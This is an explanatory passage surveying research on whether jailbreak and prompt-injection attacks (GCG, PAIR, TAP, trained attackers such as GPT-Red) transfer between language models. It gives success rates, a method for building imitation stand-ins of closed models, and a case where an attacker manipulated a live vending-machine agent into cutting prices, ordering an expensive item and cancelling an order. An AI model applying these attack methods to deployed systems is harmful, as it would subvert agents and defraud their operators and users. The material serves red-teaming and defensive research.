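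The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes worked on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained that way.

The pattern is clearer on newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) built GCG suffixes for prompt injection on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven others. Of the attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B, between 24% and 30% also worked on Qwen3-235B, a far larger model in the same family, and about 22% worked on a version of it that reasons before acting. Fewer than 2% of them worked on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 7.7% for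 suffixes built to work on many tasks and 1.9% for those built for one.

*Learning to Inject* reports that its trained attacker writes suffixes that also work on unseen tasks and other model families. The attacker is a language model that learned by trial and error, without gradients from the target, so it had less opportunity to exploit one model's internal details.

### Readable attacks carry over better

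PAIR's attacks, which are written in ordinary prose, had already transferred better than GCG's suffixes in 2023 and 2024. Chao and colleagues sent the prompts that had worked on one model to other models unchanged. The table shows the share that still worked.

| Attack | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, found on GPT-4 | 71% | 65% | – | 44% | 2% |
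| PAIR, found on Vicuna | – | 52% | 27% | 25% | 1% |
| GCG, found on Vicuna | – | 57% | 4% | 4% | 0% |

None of the three rows exceeds 2% on either Claude model. GCG did slightly better than PAIR on GPT-3.5, but PAIR's prompts were about six times as likely to transfer to GPT-4 and Gemini. Chao and colleagues think this is because readable prompts exploit weaknesses in how models handle meaning, and models trained on similar data tend to share those weaknesses.

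Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the comparison with TAP, their branching version of PAIR. Of the 45 attacks TAP found on GPT-4, 31 worked on GPT-4o, 28 on Gemini Pro, 25 on GPT-3.5 and 5 on Claude 3 Opus. Of the 49 it found on Vicuna, 20 worked on GPT-4o, 27 on Gemini Pro, 11 on GPT-3.5 and 4 on Claude 3 Opus. None of these attacks worked on Llama 2.

Mehrotra and colleagues report much lower transfer rates for GCG than the PAIR paper does. In their tests, only 4 of 50 suffixes found on Vicuna (8%) worked on GPT-3.5, compared with 57% in the PAIR paper. The two teams used different versions of GPT-3.5, different requests and different judges, and Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that developers may have updated their models to resist GCG. Transfer rates are therefore no easier to compare between studies than other attack success rates.

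In both papers, attacks found on GPT-4 transferred to other models better than attacks found on Vicuna, which was much easier to break. An attack that gets past a resistant model is more likely to work on a weaker one too.

The first Gray Swan competition, in which people attacked agents built on 22 models, produced the same pattern in 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers replayed attacks found on each model against all the others. Attacks that had beaten OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred best, while o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were especially vulnerable to attacks found on other models. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to fail on the same attacks. The selected attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which was in the competition.

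Most of the winning attacks were closely tailored to one scenario and one model, but some were templates that a person could fill with almost any harmful task. One template worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33% on both Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R. The organisers warn that agents from different companies could therefore fail at the same time.

These results are the best evidence that attacks can transfer between different developers' models, but they don't measure how often a typical attack transfers. The organisers replayed attacks that had already succeeded and passed a stricter judge. They kept up to five per scenario and model pair, so the sample leaves out the great majority of the 1.8 million attempts.

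### Why models share weaknesses

Zou and colleagues noticed that their suffixes worked especially well on GPT models and suggested this was because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna may have picked up some of ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its style. This would explain the results on GPT-3.5 but not all the transfer, since the same suffixes also had some success on PaLM 2.

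A more general hypothesis is that attacks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and sampled ten replies to each attack from every model. They measured an attack's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave those ten replies for harmful helpfulness.

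To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its internal activity at the end of each prompt. They then listed, for every prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is

pairs of neighbours on both models' lists / pairs of neighbours on either list.

Suppose the lists had two entries instead of 100. For a question about baking bread, one model's nearest prompts are about pizza dough and cake, and the other's are about pizza dough and yeast. One of the three different prompts appears in both lists, so the similarity for that question is 1/3. Because all the prompts are harmless, the measure does not depend on what the models refuse.

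The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted whether it would work on the other. Attack strength was never a weak predictor between very similar models, though it was a strong predictor between some dissimilar ones. The link between similarity and predictability was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The score that Angell and colleagues used measures how well an attack's strength on one model predicts whether it works on a second, not how often attacks transfer. It is the chance that an attack that works on the second model was stronger on the first than an attack that fails. If only one of ten attacks works on the second model, and it was also the strongest on the first, the score is a perfect 1 even though nine attacks did not transfer.

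In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. After training, the imitating model represented text more like the other model did, and attacks built on it worked better on the other model. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves, though imitation may have changed other things too, such as the style of the replies.

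The experiment also supports the guess about Vicuna. It means an outsider could make a stand-in for a closed model from its ordinary answers, without collecting any harmful ones, and then run a white-box search on the stand-in.

Attacks that beat o3 transferred to weaker models better than attacks that beat weaker models transferred to o3. Similarity between models can't alone explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The strength of the attack and the resistance of the target must also matter. Angell and colleagues include attack strength in their explanation, but their score for each pair of models averages the two directions, which hides any difference between them.

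### Trained attackers on models they have not seen

An attacker can generalise by writing attacks that work on many models, or by finding out which model it faces and adapting. RL-Hammer and PISmith can do only the first because they write their attacks without seeing the target's replies. They would produce much the same attacks for any target, so how well they generalise depends almost entirely on how well their attacks transfer.

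RL-Hammer gives attacks the highest reward when they break both of its target models, which favours attacks that transfer. But many of its attackers still failed on models they had not trained against.

*Climbing the Hill* reports a better result from September 2026. Its attacker, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra in stages of increasing difficulty. Without further training, it succeeded on six other models, and it also got past SecOPD, a defence that trains a model to resist adaptive injections. The researchers highlight its high success rate on GPT-6-Luna, where a developer could use the attacker as it is.

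The difference from RL-Hammer may again come from the target. OpenAI had trained the GPT-5.6 models against GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6-Terra is very hard to attack, much more so than an ordinary Llama model. But the target did not change while this attacker learned, so the result also shows that an attacker can generalise to new models without self-play.

Prompted attackers had shown some of this breadth much earlier. In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023), models tried to persuade one another to accept wrong sums, a harmless substitute for a jailbreak. GPT-4 wrote the most effective attacks against every model tested. The GPT models' attacks often fooled PaLM 2 and other GPT models but seldom the Claude models.

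### GPT-Red on other OpenAI models

GPT-Red can adapt to its target because it can test draft attacks and read what the target did in response. In the early run against nine frozen defenders, OpenAI tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, and they did not always work. OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and exploit its particular weaknesses.

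The conclusion is reasonable but not certain, since an attack that fits one model by luck can also fail on others. The attacker's success against all nine models makes adaptation more likely. But it had trained against all nine, so the test shows that its attacks were specialised and doesn't show how well it would do against a model it hadn't trained against.

OpenAI's test with saved copies of attacker and defender comes closer to answering that question, because later attackers also did better against defenders from training stages they had not faced. But these experiments were smaller than the final GPT-Red run. The defenders were also successive versions of a single model, so the test shows only that the attacker's skill extended to versions other than its latest opponent.

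OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on held-out GPT versions, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This is attack transfer, since GPT-Red could not revise the attacks for the older models. It fits the results from GPT-4 and o3, where attacks that beat a resistant model also beat weaker ones. It also shows that attacks tailored to one model can work on others from the same developer.

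OpenAI's description suggests, but doesn't state outright, that GPT-5.1 was among the held-out versions. If it was, GPT-Red's 84% success rate in the competition scenarios is evidence that the attacker generalises to a new model as well as to new scenarios. GPT-Red did far worse against GPT-5.6, but that is the hardest case, because OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's own attacks.

### A live vending machine

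OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a working system outside its training. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an agent called Vendy. The agent talks to customers on Slack, keeps track of stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a simulated copy, where it could send messages and see which tools the agent used. It had to make the agent do three things:

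- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red developed its attack on the copy, then used it on the live agent and achieved all three goals. OpenAI told those responsible about the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result.

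The case shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a real deployment with a different harness, and that GPT-Red could learn enough about an unfamiliar system to break it. But the simulation closely matched the real agent, and OpenAI doesn't say which model either one used. If both used the same model, the case doesn't show that the attack transfers between models. It also involves only one system, with little at stake, and the owner may have protected it less carefully than a bank would protect a payments agent.

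### Why poor attack transfer can be a good sign

The organisers of the first Gray Swan competition suggest measuring an attack's strength by how well it transfers. That makes sense for a single attack, since one that breaks ten models is more dangerous than one that breaks only one. But an attacker can also achieve high average transfer by using one general technique and giving up wherever it fails, as the second attacker in the calendar example did.

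An attacker like GPT-Red is rewarded for breaking the defender it trains against, and gets no extra reward if the attack also works on other models. It may even do better by tailoring the attack to that defender, for example by copying the way the defender phrases its reasoning. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning lost most of its effect when they removed the target's own style, which suggests that a forgery that works well on one model could work poorly on another.

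PAIR's attacks transferred from GPT-4 to Vicuna at a higher rate than TAP's, but TAP produced more working attacks on both models. TAP found attacks on GPT-4 for 45 of 50 requests, and 29 of those attacks (64%) also worked on Vicuna. PAIR found attacks for 30 requests, and 23 of those (77%) also worked on Vicuna. Perhaps TAP's additional successes were on harder requests, where an attack had to fit GPT-4 more closely.

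Poor transfer alone doesn't show that an attacker is versatile. GCG's suffixes also fail on most other models, because the search has overfitted and can't adapt to a target without access to its gradients. To tell a versatile attacker from an overfitted one, a researcher has to rerun the attacker on the new model and see whether it succeeds, rather than replay the old attacks unchanged.

### What an outsider could do with the attacks

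The distinction also affects how much damage a leak would do. Someone who obtained GPT-Red's attacks, but not GPT-Red itself, would have text tailored to particular OpenAI models. The replay test suggests the attacks would work best on older models, so companies that still run them would be the most exposed. The attacks would probably work less well on models OpenAI has since trained to resist them, and nobody has published how well they would work on other developers' models.

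A failed attack can still be useful, because small changes are sometimes enough to make it work. In 2023, one member of Zou's team reworded the requests on which the GCG suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them to work. An outsider could likewise give the leaked attacks to an ordinary language model as examples and ask for versions that suit a new target, so the technique may transfer even if the exact wording does not.

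Someone who obtained GPT-Red could use it to write new attacks for each target, including models released later. They would still need to query the target many times, and would see less of its behaviour than GPT-Red did in training. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, which therefore gives more protection than keeping individual attacks secret would.

### Models from other developers

OpenAI and La Malfa et al. have both tested self-play attackers on models they weren't trained against, but neither names a target from another developer. All the GPT-Red targets that OpenAI lists are its own models. OpenAI also says imitation reasoning works on a "wide range of models", which may include other developers' models, but it doesn't identify them. The vending machine came from another company, but it could have run on an OpenAI model.

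La Malfa and colleagues describe their attacks on the original Qwen models as a transfer test, but the attacker and defender both started from those models. They used only Qwen2.5 models in their tests.

This gap matters because GCG's suffixes also transferred reasonably well within the Qwen family but failed on GPT-5 and Claude. A self-play attacker that can test its drafts should do better than a fixed suffix, since it can drop what fails and try something else. But it might also rely on having learned the habits of years of related OpenAI models, such as how they phrase their reasoning. Letting GPT-Red attack Claude and Gemini agents, with the same number of queries as on OpenAI's models, would show how well its skill transfers. Replaying its old attacks on the same agents would show how much of any success came from adapting.
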